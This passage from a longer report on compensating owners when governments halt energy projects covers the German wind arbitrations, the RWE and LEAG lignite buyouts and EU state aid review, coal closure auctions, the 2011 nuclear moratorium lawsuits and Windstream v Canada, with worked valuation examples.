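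Germany has not yet had to pay. It asked the tribunal to correct parts of the award, but in April 2025 the tribunal changed little except parts of its decision on costs. In August 2025 Germany applied to have the award annulled. STRABAG's *Notes on the items in the consolidated balance sheet* estimates that the annulment case will take about two years, and the group has not recorded the award as money owed to it. STRABAG owns 51 per cent of each subsidiary, so its share would be about €123 million before interest. UNCTAD lists the case as pending.

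The subsidiaries also asked a federal court in Washington to enforce the award. *Germany Faces €334M Wind Energy Arbitration Award In DC* (Sullivan, 2025) puts it at €334.5 million. The US Supreme Court has declined to hear Spain's appeal in similar enforcement cases, but Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases* reports that Spain is still fighting them.

### How to get a price from other sales

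The most obvious evidence of a project's value is the price its owner recently paid for it or could have sold it for. Cornerstone Research's *Market approach or comparables* notes that this may not work if nobody has traded the asset recently or the last sale was not between independent parties. The valuer then has to use sales of similar assets.

To compare projects of different sizes, the valuer converts each sale price into a price per unit. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Valuation approaches and the financial crisis part 1 market methods* (2011) gives examples including value per subscriber for telecoms companies, per unit of proven reserves for mines, and per bottle for champagne houses. For a wind farm, the natural unit is the megawatt (MW) of planned capacity.

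Suppose the state stops a 500 MW project that has a permit but no date for its grid connection. The valuer finds three sales from the year before:

| What the buyer got | Capacity | Price | Price per MW | Adjusted price per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit and a grid connection date | 300 MW | €90m | €300,000 | €149,000 |
| Permit, no grid connection date | 400 MW | €66m | €165,000 | €165,000 |
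| Application only | 200 MW | €10m | €50,000 | €140,000 |

The second sale was at the right stage, so it needs no adjustment. For the first, the valuer assumes that a project without a connection date has a 60 per cent chance of getting one, and that it would reach that stage two years later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, €300,000 × 0.6 / 1.1² is about €149,000.

The third sale needs an adjustment in the other direction. Its buyer paid €50,000 per MW, expected to spend another €6,000 per MW on the application, and had a 40 per cent chance of receiving a permit. If failure would have left the buyer with nothing, it must have valued a permitted project at about €56,000 / 0.4 = €140,000 per MW.

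The adjusted prices average about €151,000 per MW, which makes the 500 MW project worth €76 million. The valuer then subtracts whatever the owner can still get for the project, such as a payment for its survey data.

The adjustments greatly affect the valuation. Multiplying the first buyer's unadjusted price per MW by 500 MW gives €150 million, while the third buyer's gives €25 million. NERA similarly says that its assessment accounted for permit rules and differences in project stage.

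### Where sale prices mislead

This method avoids forecasting decades of electricity prices, but it still requires estimating probabilities. If the chance of a grid connection in the example is 80 per cent instead of 60, the first sale implies a value of €198,000 per MW, and the project's value based on that sale rises from €74 million to €99 million. An expert who wants a higher figure can adjust these probabilities as easily as a discount rate. But the starting prices come from buyers who were risking their own money, not from an expert hired for the case.

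There are usually too few sales of unfinished projects to provide a good sample. With only three sales, one unusual buyer, such as a company that owns the neighbouring site and can share a cable, can distort the result. NICArb's *Other methods for valuing damages in arbitration* (2022) warns that a price may differ from value when the parties were not independent, lacked relevant information or had to sell. Even after removing such sales, a valuer will probably overestimate the value of an ordinary project, because projects that nobody wanted to buy have no sale price to include.

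The headline price may also include money that the buyer pays only if the project succeeds. If the second buyer agreed to pay €26 million at signing and another €40 million once the project had a grid connection, and the chance of a connection was 60 per cent, the expected payment would be €50 million. That lowers the price from €165,000 to €125,000 per MW, before any discount for the delay in the second payment.

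Adjusting the sale price for policy changes is harder. A company that bought a German offshore wind project before the reforms paid for the chance of getting a permit, a grid connection and a guaranteed price for its electricity. The full sale price is a good measure of the loss if the state unlawfully took away all three. It is too high if the state wrongly refused the permit but was free to withdraw the guaranteed price, and the sale contract will not show how much the buyer paid for each.

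Sales after the reform understate a project's value because buyers who expect the state to cancel permits will pay little for them. If valuers relied on these prices, a state could reduce the compensation it owes by announcing its plans early. A valuer therefore looks for sales before buyers knew of the measure, but prices from too long before reflect different subsidies and construction costs. The right date is particularly hard to choose when the state changes the rules in stages, as Germany did.

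Foreign sales can enlarge the sample, but their prices also reflect foreign policy. A permit in a country that guarantees a grid connection is worth more than one in a country that does not, so the valuer must again estimate what the connection is worth. After enough of these adjustments, a discounted cash flow calculation with clearly stated assumptions may be easier for a tribunal to check than the adjusted prices.

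### Mainstream's loss without a breach

Mainstream applied in June and July 2008 to build three wind farms in the German North Sea with a combined capacity of about 1,130 MW. Larger turbines could have raised this to more than 1,600 MW. According to extracts from the award in Transnational Dispute Management's *Mainstream Renewable Power Ltd and others v Federal Republic of Germany* (2026), rule changes in 2012 delayed approval indefinitely, and the 2017 Act then cancelled any rights arising from the applications.

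The company and its affiliates claimed €353 million. That is about €312,000 per MW at the capacity originally planned, or about €221,000 at the larger planned capacity. A valuer who uses a price per MW therefore has to decide which capacity a buyer would have considered realistic.

The tribunal never reached that question. In its award, it described the changes as depriving the investors of almost all the value of their initial investment, but found that Germany had neither treated them unfairly nor expropriated them. The arbitrators rejected the claim unanimously, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors’ 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026). Each side had to pay its own legal costs and half the costs of the proceedings.

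The Strabag and Mainstream tribunals both accepted jurisdiction despite the EU-law objection that Germany had already raised against Vattenfall. Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) reports the Strabag ruling, and the Mainstream ruling is in the award itself.

The explanation must therefore lie in the investors' expectations or in how each tribunal judged them. The Mainstream tribunal examined whether Germany had made specific commitments on approval, grid connection and financial incentives. Mainstream had only applications, while UNCTAD's description of Strabag's investment includes permits. A company with a permit has more reason to expect to be allowed to build than one whose application has been pending for years.

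This probably explains only part of the gap. The constitutional court saw little difference between an application and a permit without a grid connection, because neither meant that a wind farm was close to being built. The two tribunals also seem to have disagreed about how far investors can rely on general legislation. Antolín Fernández Antuña, one of the Mainstream arbitrators, wrote separately that Germany had lawfully used its regulatory powers to expand wind energy to protect the climate and the environment. The same defence was available against Strabag. The Mainstream tribunal knew of the earlier award, but treaty tribunals do not have to follow one another.

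This uncertainty can matter more to an owner than any dispute between valuers. Strabag's choice of valuation method may have doubled its recovery compared with its costs, but an equally careful valuation could not have helped Mainstream.

### The example project

Suppose a valuer of the example project finds two sales. A finished plant sold for €90 per licensed unit, and a licensed site with no construction sold for €8 per licensed unit.

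The first sale suggests that the example project, with its 10 million licensed units, would be worth €900 million when finished a year from now. The owner must spend €200 million at that point, which leaves €700 million, or €636 million today at a 10 per cent discount rate. This is close to the €656 million from the discounted cash flow calculation, as expected if buyers of finished plants make similar forecasts.

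The second sale values the licensed site at €80 million. Its buyer would have to pay for the whole plant, while the example project already has €400 million of work done. If that work saves a buyer the full €400 million, the example project is worth €480 million.

| Evidence | Value today | Loss after selling the equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale of a finished plant | €636m | €536m |
| Sale of a finished plant, with an even chance that this one fails | €227m | €127m |
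| Sale of an unbuilt site, plus all the work done | €480m | €380m |
| Sale of an unbuilt site, if a buyer must redo €100m of the work | €380m | €280m |

The even chance of failure affects the valuation in the same way as in the previous section. A valuer who relied on the finished plant's price without checking for that risk would overstate the loss by €409 million.

The constitutional court's wind order fits this project poorly because its owner has more than surveys and paperwork: it has a half-built plant, which is property. The order would matter if the state had stopped the project before construction. If the owner had spent €15 million on investigations by then, and the state could reuse €5 million worth of them in time, the owner would receive €5 million.

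## Negotiating a buyout and checking it for overpayment

Often neither the owner nor the state can tell whether a court would award the owner nothing, its costs or its lost profits, so both may prefer to agree on a sum. Germany did this when it decided to end coal power by 2038. It promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG, the main lignite (soft brown coal) company in eastern Germany, €1.75 billion for closing their plants early. No court had ordered these payments, so the European Commission, which polices subsidies in the European Union, examined whether Germany was paying too much. It opened its investigation in March 2021 and took almost three years to approve the RWE payment and almost five to approve LEAG's.

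### What each side could get without a deal

Both sides' fallback was a closure law followed by lawsuits. RWE put its total damage at €8.7 billion, with €5.5 billion in lost profits and €3.2 billion in extra costs, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024). Leaving aside legal costs and delay, a 30 per cent chance of winning that whole sum would be worth €2.6 billion. A doubtful claim can therefore support a large settlement, though nobody has published evidence that RWE reasoned this way.

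The Commission thought the claim was worth nothing. RWE would keep its plants and land, so a closure law would only restrict their use. Fourteen of its sixteen units would have been fully written off by their closing dates, and nearly all of them had time to wind down. The Commission also cited a 2009 ruling on cages for laying hens, in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that owners have no right to be exempt from new rules until their investment has paid off. RWE pointed to the nuclear settlement, but no statute had guaranteed lignite plants a fixed quantity of output.

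A treaty claim was also a weak fallback. RWE could not sue its own state under an investment treaty. LEAG's Czech owners could have tried, but they would have faced the same EU-law objection that Germany raised against Vattenfall. RWE had met that objection when it and a Dutch affiliate sought €1.4 billion from the Netherlands over a ban on coal power. Law360's *Investors’ $1.4B Euro ICSID Claim Ended After German Court Bars Intra-EU Claims* (2024) reports that they dropped the case after Germany's highest civil court declared the claim impermissible.

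The German government still had reasons to pay. Lignite plants and their mines have to close on a coordinated schedule, which a lawsuit could have disrupted for years. The government also wanted the companies' consent for political reasons, because they are large employers in poor regions. In return for the money, RWE and LEAG gave up all claims in national courts and before arbitration tribunals. They also agreed that the state could move closures planned for the 2030s forward by three years without paying more. The government told the Commission that the waiver was valuable but hard to quantify.

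A waiver is only useful if it covers everyone who might sue. Shareholders can often bring their own claims under investment treaties, so a waiver from the operating company alone is not enough. LEAG's amended contract, the Bundestag's *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025), therefore takes effect only when the parent companies and the individuals behind them have also signed a waiver. If the list of signatories is incomplete, Germany has a week to demand additional ones.

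### When compensation counts as state aid

EU law generally forbids state aid, meaning public money that favours particular companies in ways that distort competition, unless the Commission approves it. Paying a company only what the state already owes it does not favour it, so the EU's Court of Justice held in *Asteris* (1988) that damages are not state aid. A court judgment against the state is good evidence of what it owes, but an agreement between the state and the company is much weaker evidence, because both sides may have reasons to settle on a generous figure.

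The Commission therefore considered the minimum compensation German law would have required if the government had simply ordered RWE to close its plants, and concluded that it was zero. Even on a view more favourable to RWE, it thought a court would award compensation only for the two newest units, whose book value in 2030 would have been about €570 million. Because the €2.6 billion was a single sum for the whole phase-out, the Commission treated all of it as aid and did not try to separate out any part that Germany might have owed.

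The government's 2021 bill discussed the same question for the nuclear payments. The argument that these payments fell outside state aid control was stronger because the Federal Constitutional Court had already required a remedy. But the court did not set a price, so the argument is weaker for any part of the €33.22 per megawatt-hour that exceeds what the constitution required. An arbitral award does not automatically exempt a payment from state aid rules either. In 2015 the Commission treated Romania's payment of a treaty award to the Micula brothers, two Swedish investors, as unlawful aid.

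A payment that counts as state aid can still be lawful. The Commission's 2022 guidelines let states compensate owners for the lost profits and extra costs that result from closing a profitable coal plant early, provided the sum is no larger than necessary. German law set the minimum the government had to pay and the aid rules set the maximum, so the Commission could find that RWE was entitled to nothing and still let it keep €2.6 billion.

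### Why the Commission objected to the first calculation

Germany's first model compared closing the plants on the agreed dates with running them until the end of their technical lives, estimated at up to 70 years. It included profits from as far ahead as 2061.

The Commission doubted that such old plants could run that long without expensive upgrades. It also noted that the price projections dated from 2018, before a sharp rise in the price of carbon dioxide (CO2) permits, which lignite plants need in large numbers. Germany had supplied figures for only two individual units and had not shown how the result changed with different assumptions. The model also counted only the mining costs that vary with output, although most of the cost of a lignite mine is fixed.

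The discount rate was 7.5 per cent. As in the Reko Diq valuation, discounting gave the most distant years little weight. The 2030s mattered more, since €100 million in 2035 was worth about €36 million in 2021. Whether a lignite plant would make or lose money in 2035 depended mainly on that year's carbon price, which no market quoted.

In October 2022, Germany and RWE changed the deal so that RWE would close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038. Two older units of about 600 MW each could run 15 months longer than planned, to save gas during the energy crisis. The compensation stayed at €2.6 billion. Germany argued that the extra income from the older units helped offset the losses after 2030, which means RWE received part of its compensation as permission to keep operating.

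### The calculation that the Commission accepted

The consultancy r2b then prepared a much narrower calculation, dated December 2022. It estimated what nine units with closing dates from the end of 2020 to March 2025 would have earned if they had kept running until the end of 2026. It left out the seven units due to close later, because Germany only had to show that part of RWE's loss already exceeded the payment.

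| Input | Assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Power and CO2 prices, units already closed | Average futures prices in the two weeks before closure |
| Power and CO2 prices, other units | Average futures prices from 21 October to 4 November 2022 |
| Lignite | €1.5 variable and €4.7 fixed mining cost per MWh of heat |
| Effect of keeping the plants open | Power prices 1.7% lower in 2023, rising to 3.2% lower in 2026 |
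| Discount rate | 7.5% |

Futures are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. Lignite operators normally use them to sell their power and buy their CO2 permits up to about three years ahead. So RWE could have locked in the modelled margin, and the valuer did not have to guess future prices. The Commission accepted this reasoning for the years up to 2025 but disregarded 2026, which lay beyond the usual three years.

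The fourth line of the table corrects for the rise in electricity prices caused by closing several large power stations, which valuers can easily miss. If a valuer applied the higher price to the closed plants, the owner would receive compensation for profits the plants would not have earned had they stayed open.

The dates had a very large effect. The table below uses yearly average prices for day-ahead power and CO2 permits, taken from the Commission's decision. It assumes a plant that emits one tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour and turns 36 per cent of the lignite's heat into electricity. The last column shows what remains before subtracting the plant's own fixed costs.

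| Year | Power price | CO2 permits | Lignite | Left per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | €30.5 | €25 | €17.2 | –€11.7 |
| 2021 | €96.8 | €53 | €17.2 | €26.6 |
| 2022 | €235.4 | €81 | €17.2 | €137.2 |

In a weak year like 2020, leaving out the fixed mining costs would make the plant seem to earn a small profit, because the lignite would cost only €4.2 per megawatt-hour.

RWE's Niederaußem plant had two units of almost the same size. One closed at the end of 2020, and Germany claimed no lost profit for it. The other closed a year later, after prices had risen, and Germany included it in the lost profit. Most of the difference probably comes from how market expectations changed in a year.

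### Why the modelled loss exceeded the payment

The calculation put RWE's lost profits at €2.3 billion before discounting, less than the €2.6 billion it was to receive. The modelled loss exceeded the compensation only in present value, at €2.2 billion against €1.7 billion. This is because RWE would have earned most of the profits by 2025, whereas the state would pay €173 million a year from 2020 to 2023 and €318 million a year from 2024 to 2029, without interest.

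The €1.7 billion present value seems low. If the first four instalments arrive together at the end of 2023, discounting all ten at 7.5 per cent gives about €2.0 billion at the end of 2022. Germany mentioned inflation as a further reason for the low present value, so the consultants may also have reduced the payments for inflation. If the 7.5 per cent already allowed for inflation, as company discount rates usually do, they would have counted it twice. Excluding 2026, the lost profits also come to €2.0 billion, which would leave no margin.

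The choice of discount rate is questionable too. A rate of 7.5 per cent suits the uncertain profits of a power station, but a contractual payment from the German state carries very little risk. At 2.5 per cent, the instalments are worth about €2.4 billion, which is more than even the undiscounted modelled loss. Germany maintained that a different rate would not change the outcome.

None of this proves that RWE got too much, because the calculation was incomplete and partly out of date. It used an end date of April 2024 for a temporary cap on power revenues, but the cap ended in June 2023, and correcting this alone adds €181 million to the loss. It also left out income from selling heat, extra mining costs and all the profits of the newest and most efficient units. The Commission's conclusion may well be right, but its comparison of €2.2 billion with €1.7 billion makes the margin look safer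 than it was.

### Would the plants have closed anyway?

Several critics told the Commission that rising carbon prices would have shut the plants without any payment. The environmental law group ClientEarth and the energy supplier Green Planet Energy expected the market to close them well before 2038. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, estimated that RWE would have to spend €19.5 billion on carbon permits by 2039, which would leave no profit to compensate.

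To estimate the alleged overpayment, Greenpeace replaced the government's power and carbon prices, deducted the fixed costs that the companies save by closing a plant, and limited compensation to three years of lost profit per plant. Together, these changes reduced the two companies' combined compensation from about €4.4 billion to at most €154 million for RWE and €189 million for LEAG.

The critics' forecast for the early 2020s proved wrong because Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up power prices and made lignite very profitable. Their argument about the 2030s was never really tested, since the revised calculation stopped at 2026 and the Commission did not have to decide whether RWE's newest plants would have kept running until 2038.

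ClientEarth pointed out a problem with this shortcut. If profits lost by 2026 justify the whole payment, Germany seems to be paying for closures that had mostly happened already, and the money does nothing to bring about the 2030 closures. The Commission answered that RWE had closed its first units because it expected the agreed payment.

A group of local energy companies objected that Germany had promised the money based on one forecast and then defended it with wartime prices that nobody had foreseen. This seems to me the strongest criticism. RWE signed its contract in February 2021, and a buyer valuing the old plants that month would have paid little for them. The Commission instead used the prices at each closing date, reasoning that RWE gave up a plant's profits only when it closed the plant. That is defensible, but it means a later crisis could justify a sum that might have been too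 high when the parties agreed on it.

### LEAG's conditional payment

The same shortcut was not available for LEAG, whose plants close in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038. The Commission's guidelines normally require an updated calculation when a plant closes more than three years after the state awards the compensation. LEAG opposed an update, arguing that contracts are meant to settle who bears the risk of changing prices and that reopening the sum would destroy the certainty both sides had bargained for.

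LEAG eventually accepted a sum that depends partly on later events, so the €1.75 billion became a maximum. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the fixed part covers payments to workers who lose their jobs, extra costs of restoring the mines and lost interest on the savings set aside for that work. A formula will determine the lost profits when the plants actually close.

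The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2025), a committee report on the change in the law, explains that LEAG was previously due 15 equal instalments of about €91.5 million, after the state had repaid money that LEAG had already put into its restoration funds. Combining this with the amended contract gives the following split:

| Part of the payment | Amount |
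| --- | --- |
| Repayment of earlier deposits, at the end of 2025 | about €377m |
| Five fixed instalments, 2025 to 2029 | about €458m |
| Most that the formulas can add, by 2042 | about €916m |

In 2024 the economy ministry had described a different split, which World Energy reported as about €1.2 billion for social costs and mines and only €550 million for lost earnings. The contract is later and binding, so more of LEAG's money appears to be at risk than the ministry's figures suggested.

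The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, will calculate the conditional part each year from a report that LEAG must submit by the end of June. Until 2039, a yearly limit of about €91.5 million keeps the payments close to the old schedule. If the formulas produce €150 million in one year, LEAG receives €91.5 million and has to wait for the rest. If they produce nothing, the unused amount raises the next year's limit. Payments stop when the total reaches €1.75 billion, or in 2042 at the latest.

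According to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025), the Bundestag approved the amendments on 6 November 2025 and the Commission announced its approval on 18 November.

A conditional payment helps because two sides can agree on what to pay in each possible future without agreeing on which future is likely. Suppose a plant would have earned €1 billion if carbon stayed cheap and nothing if it became expensive. The owner thinks cheap carbon has an 80 per cent chance and wants €800 million. The state thinks the chance is 20 per cent and offers €200 million. A fixed payment of €500 million would be too low for the owner and too high for the state, but both could accept a contract that pays €1 billion if carbon stays cheap and nothing otherwise. Such a contract also addresses the criticism of the RWE deal, since the state pays for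 lost profits only if the plant would have earned them.

A closed plant has no accounts, so although the regulator can look up the price of power in 2036, it cannot observe how often the plant would have broken down or what its repairs would have cost. The formula has to assume these things in advance, and a bad assumption causes an error every year. The formula should also depend on prices that the owner cannot influence, because an owner that supplies the figures has an interest in making the plant look more profitable.

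The cap on LEAG's compensation also makes the bargain lopsided. LEAG gets at most €1.75 billion, however profitable lignite would have been, and about half of that if lignite would have been worthless. The mines must be restored in either case, so LEAG may have to put its own money into the restoration funds if the conditional payments aren't made. Administration costs little by comparison, as the Bundestag committee expected the regulator to need four extra staff and about €0.6 million a year.

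### Letting owners name a price, or paying the book value

For hard coal, Germany held auctions in which owners offered to close plants for a price per megawatt of capacity, and it accepted the more favourable offers up to a price ceiling. In the first auction, in 2020, the Bundesnetzagentur accepted bids for 4,788 MW. The average successful bid was about €66,000 per MW, against a ceiling of €165,000, and the accepted bids totalled roughly €317 million.

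An owner usually knows better than the state what its plant will earn, but if it bids far above that value in an auction, it may lose the compensation to another owner. Under the law, plants still open after the last auctions faced forced closure without compensation. This pressure made the average bid lower than a willing seller's price.

RWE's €2.6 billion for about 8,800 MW of lignite capacity comes to about €295,000 per MW, more than four times the average bid. Much of that gap could reflect a real difference in value, since lignite is cheaper to burn than imported hard coal and the deal also covers mines. Germany argued that an auction would not have worked for lignite. RWE and LEAG owned 90 per cent of the capacity, and closing one plant affects the mine that supplies the others. With only two large bidders, each could have asked for a price near the ceiling.

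The Canadian province of Alberta used accounting figures instead. In 2016 it agreed to pay three companies about C$97 million a year until 2030, C$1.36 billion in total, to stop burning coal at plants that could otherwise have run for longer. It reportedly tied the payments to net book value, a sunk-cost measure that takes what a company paid for its plant and subtracts recorded depreciation, the part of the cost already used up.

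Net book value is easy to check and requires no forecast. It would have given RWE about €570 million for the power stations, less than a quarter of the agreed sum, because only the two newest units would have had any value left in 2030. That figure excludes land, and a fair comparison would have to add the mines.

Book value is also a poor guide to what a plant can earn, since a fully depreciated plant may still be profitable and a new one may lose money every year. The closure itself can lower book value, because companies write off their plants faster once they know the closing date. Germany therefore calculated the €570 million as if RWE had kept its original depreciation schedule.

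### A shareholder outside the bargain

A buyout does not bind owners who never agreed to it. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (AET), an electricity company owned by the Swiss canton of Ticino, holds 15.84 per cent of a hard-coal plant in Lünen, in western Germany. As Chambers explains, the plant must close by 2030 or 2031 although it is relatively new and efficient. AET started an arbitration against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2023. Germany left the treaty that December, but existing investments remain protected for another 20 years. The EU-law objection concerns investors from other member states, so AET, as a Swiss company, is also in a better position than LEAG's Czech owners.

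In a pleading published by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, Germany argues in its defence that the Lünen plant could have taken part in the closure auctions but did not. At the first auction's average price, the plant, with a capacity of roughly 750 MW, would have received about €50 million, of which AET's share would be about €8 million. Even at the ceiling price, AET's share would have been only about €20 million.

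This argument limits AET's loss only if bidding would have been a reasonable way to reduce it. AET could reply that the auction price was low because the alternative was closure without compensation, so accepting it would have meant giving up most of the value AET now claims. AET was also a minority shareholder and could not by itself submit a bid for the plant.

Germany also points to actual offers for the plant, arguing in its *Respondent's Rejoinder on the Merits and Reply on Jurisdiction*, filed on 18 May 2026, that those made in 2018 were well below expectations. The date matters, as it does with the offshore wind sales, because the German government appointed its commission on ending coal power in June 2018. The case was still pending in late June 2026, according to Investor-State Law Guide's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v. Federal Republic of Germany*.

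### The example project

Suppose the owner of the example project negotiates with the state. If a German court would compensate only the spending in the reliance window, the state must pay between €20 million and €120 million. If the aid rules allow compensation for the full lost profits, the state may pay up to €556 million, which is the owner's loss at a 10 per cent discount rate after it sells its equipment. The parties can settle anywhere between these figures.

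Instalments can make the settlement look larger than it is. If the state pays €90 million at the end of each of the next ten years, the owner can announce a €900 million deal. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, those payments are worth €553 million today and pass the overpayment check, but at 3 per cent, which is closer to a government's borrowing rate, they are worth €768 million and fail it.

Now suppose the expected €150 million a year is an average of two possibilities. The plant earns €200 million a year if the price of its product is high and €50 million if the price is low. The owner puts the chance of a high price at two in three, and the state puts it at one in three.

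| | Loss today |
| --- | --- |
| Price certain to be high | €835m |
| Price certain to be low | about zero |
| Owner's estimate | €556m |
| State's estimate | €277m |

The state could instead pay €150 million for each year from 2 to 11 in which the price is high. The yearly payment is €50 million less than the plant would have earned because the halt saves the owner the last €200 million of construction and lets it sell its equipment. If the price stays high, the payments are worth about €838 million today, almost exactly the owner's loss. If the price stays low, the owner gets nothing and has lost nothing from the halt, although it has still spent €300 million that it cannot recover. An owner with bank loans to repay might reasonably prefer a smaller guaranteed sum.

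## Valuing a temporary halt

RWE and LEAG agreed to close their plants permanently. After a temporary halt, the owner still has its plant or site and may earn most of the expected money later, so a state that paid the full value of the project would overcompensate the owner.

The loss is what the project would have been worth without the halt minus what it is worth with it, both valued on the same day. Part of this difference is the cost of delay. The owner also has standby costs, such as guards, insurance and the wages of specialists it needs to keep. The halt may also do lasting harm, for example if customers sign with a rival and never return. The valuer then subtracts the costs that the halt saves. Standby costs should not include interest on the owner's loans if the valuer has already discounted for the delay, because the discount rate covers the cost of having money tied up.

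How much the owner recovers later depends on the asset. A copper mine that stops for a year can still sell its ore afterwards, but a hotel that closes for a year permanently loses that year's bookings. Most power stations also lose the sales they miss. Owners of German reactors could recover some of theirs, because electricity that a reactor did not generate in one year remained part of its permitted production volume, which the owner could use later if it had enough time and capacity.

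### The suits over the 2011 moratorium

On 16 March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, the federal environment ministry asked the German states to order the country's seven oldest reactors off the grid for at least three months. The new closing dates became law that August, before any of the seven had restarted. Three utilities later sued for the months in between. World Nuclear News gave the amounts in World Nuclear News' *Court rejects EOn's compensation claim* and World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*:

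| Company | Reactors | Claim | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E.ON | Isar 1, Unterweser | €382m | Dismissed in Hannover, July 2016 |
| EnBW | Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1 | €261m | Dismissed in Bonn, April 2016 |
| RWE | Biblis A and B | €235m | Withdrawn |

Only RWE challenged its order straight away, in April 2011. Hesse's highest administrative court ruled in 2013 that the Biblis order was unlawful, partly because the state had not given RWE a hearing first, and the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal. E.ON and EnBW filed their damages suits in 2014, after RWE had won.

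The Bonn court agreed with EnBW that the order against it was also unlawful. The lawyers Lang and Lang (2016) report in *EnBW* that the judges found Baden-Württemberg had carried out a decision made by others without using its own discretion. The reassessment of risks after Fukushima, together with the age of the plants, did not show a specific danger that could justify a shutdown.

EnBW still lost, because German law does not let an owner accept an unlawful order without challenging it and then claim damages. A lawsuit would have suspended the order automatically, so EnBW could have kept both reactors running. The company feared that suing would lose it customers and damage its image, but the judges treated these as business considerations that did not excuse its failure to sue. The Hannover court dismissed E.ON's claim for the same reason.

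EnBW's claim against the state therefore failed because the company had not sued at once. Its claim against the federal government failed because the federal government had not issued the order. EnBW also claimed for losses up to 6 August, but the order expired in mid-June, and the court held that it had not caused the later losses. If the loss built up evenly, those last seven weeks accounted for about €93 million of the €261 million, and EnBW would not have recovered that part even if it had sued on the first day.

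EnBW's claim comes to about €1.8 million a day. The two reactors had a combined capacity of roughly 1,700 MW, so this is about €45 per megawatt-hour at full output, compared with the €33.22 that the government later paid for unused volumes. The claim may have included more than lost sales, but a higher figure makes some sense for a short halt. An owner that expects to restart in three months saves little except fuel and fuel tax, whereas one that closes a reactor for good eventually stops paying its staff too.

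### How RWE's claim ended

Unlike the other two, RWE had a ruling that the order was unlawful, but the ruling did not establish how much the order had cost. RWE's lawsuit had suspended the Biblis order, yet the plant stayed shut. A civil court would have had to decide whether the state had kept it shut by other means or RWE had chosen not to restart it.

No court put a value on the losses from the moratorium. On 9 December 2016, three days after the constitutional judgment on the closing dates, the reactor operators wrote to the parliamentary groups that they would drop their suits over the moratorium and others over nuclear waste. In *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an*, Vogt and Heil (2016) welcomed this on behalf of the Social Democrats. *Nuclear utilities waive claims / Scrap bonus for combustion engines?* (Thalman, Wehrmann and Wettengel, 2016) cites a Der Spiegel report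 that put the waived claims at €600 million to €800 million.

The companies wanted the state to take over the long-term cost of storing nuclear waste, which was more valuable to them than their claims. Under the contract of 26 June 2017, the state did so and the companies paid into a state fund for the waste. They also agreed to withdraw the listed suits, pay both sides' legal costs and never bring the same claims again. RWE therefore received no separate payment for the moratorium, and nobody can tell how much its claim contributed to the wider deal.

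DW's *Insincere offer from nuclear utilities?* (2016) reports that the anti-nuclear group Ausgestrahlt called the offer little more than a public relations exercise because the companies were still seeking €12 billion over the permanent phase-out. RWE's choice of which claims to keep supports that view. In early 2017 RWE told investors that the agreement covered the moratorium claim but not its constitutional claim or its claim for a refund of the nuclear fuel tax. RWE eventually received about €880 million from the constitutional claim.

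### What an owner should do in the first weeks

These cases suggest some fairly specific precautions:

- Find out which authority signed the order, and challenge that order before the deadline, which in Germany is usually one month.
- Check whether the challenge suspends the order. If it does, restart the plant, or get a written record of what prevents a restart.
- Do not announce that the company will accept the order. EnBW questioned the legality of the moratorium in a press release in April 2011 but said in the same statement that it would not go to court, as DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reports.
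- Apply to restart on the day the order expires. If the authority refuses, challenge the refusal separately.
- Record standby costs and lost orders from the first day, and keep them apart from ordinary spending.

A German authority can also declare an order immediately enforceable, so that a lawsuit alone does not suspend it. The owner then has to ask a court for interim relief. If the court refuses, the damages claim should not fail on the ground that the owner did not try to prevent the loss.

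A company may have political reasons for not suing. Public bodies in Baden-Württemberg owned EnBW, so the state was in effect on both sides of the case. Lang and Lang warned that managers who do not challenge an unlawful order that costs the company hundreds of millions may face claims from shareholders.

The duty to sue first is a rule of German state liability law. Other legal systems have different rules, including the American law on temporary takings, which matters for a pause in AI.

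### Windstream and the Ontario moratorium

Windstream, an American company, planned a 300 MW wind farm in Lake Ontario. It had a contract that guaranteed the price of its electricity for 20 years, but it had not yet secured the site or the permits. On 11 February 2011 the province of Ontario halted all offshore wind development, saying it needed more scientific research. Officials told Windstream by telephone that its project was only on hold.

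But the contract kept running. It let either side withdraw if events beyond their control delayed the wind farm for too long, and by May 2012 the delay was long enough that the Ontario Power Authority, the public body that was to buy the electricity, could do so. The project could no longer attract finance. Windstream had offered to build a solar plant instead, or to let the province treat the wind farm as a research project, but the authorities accepted neither.

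A state that lawfully pauses a project can still be liable if it then leaves the owner's position unresolved. Windstream brought a claim against Canada under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2016) found that Canada breached the treaty through Ontario's conduct after the moratorium began. Ontario did little of the promised research, and it neither revived Windstream's contract nor ended it. The tribunal did not find the moratorium itself to be a breach. It thought that electricity costs and an approaching election had influenced the decision, but it accepted that the province had a genuine concern about the science.

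Windstream had prepared for this outcome by valuing its loss under two but-for scenarios. In the first, Ontario never imposed a moratorium. In the second, it did so for three years but froze the contract, and the wind farm opened in 2019 instead of 2016. Windstream's experts forecast the cash flows for both. If Ontario required wind farms to stay five kilometres from the shore, they put the loss at:

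| But-for scenario | Valued at May 2012 | Valued at June 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No moratorium | CAD 278m to 370m | CAD 460m to 566m |
| Three-year moratorium, contract frozen | CAD 272m to 362m | CAD 372m to 478m |

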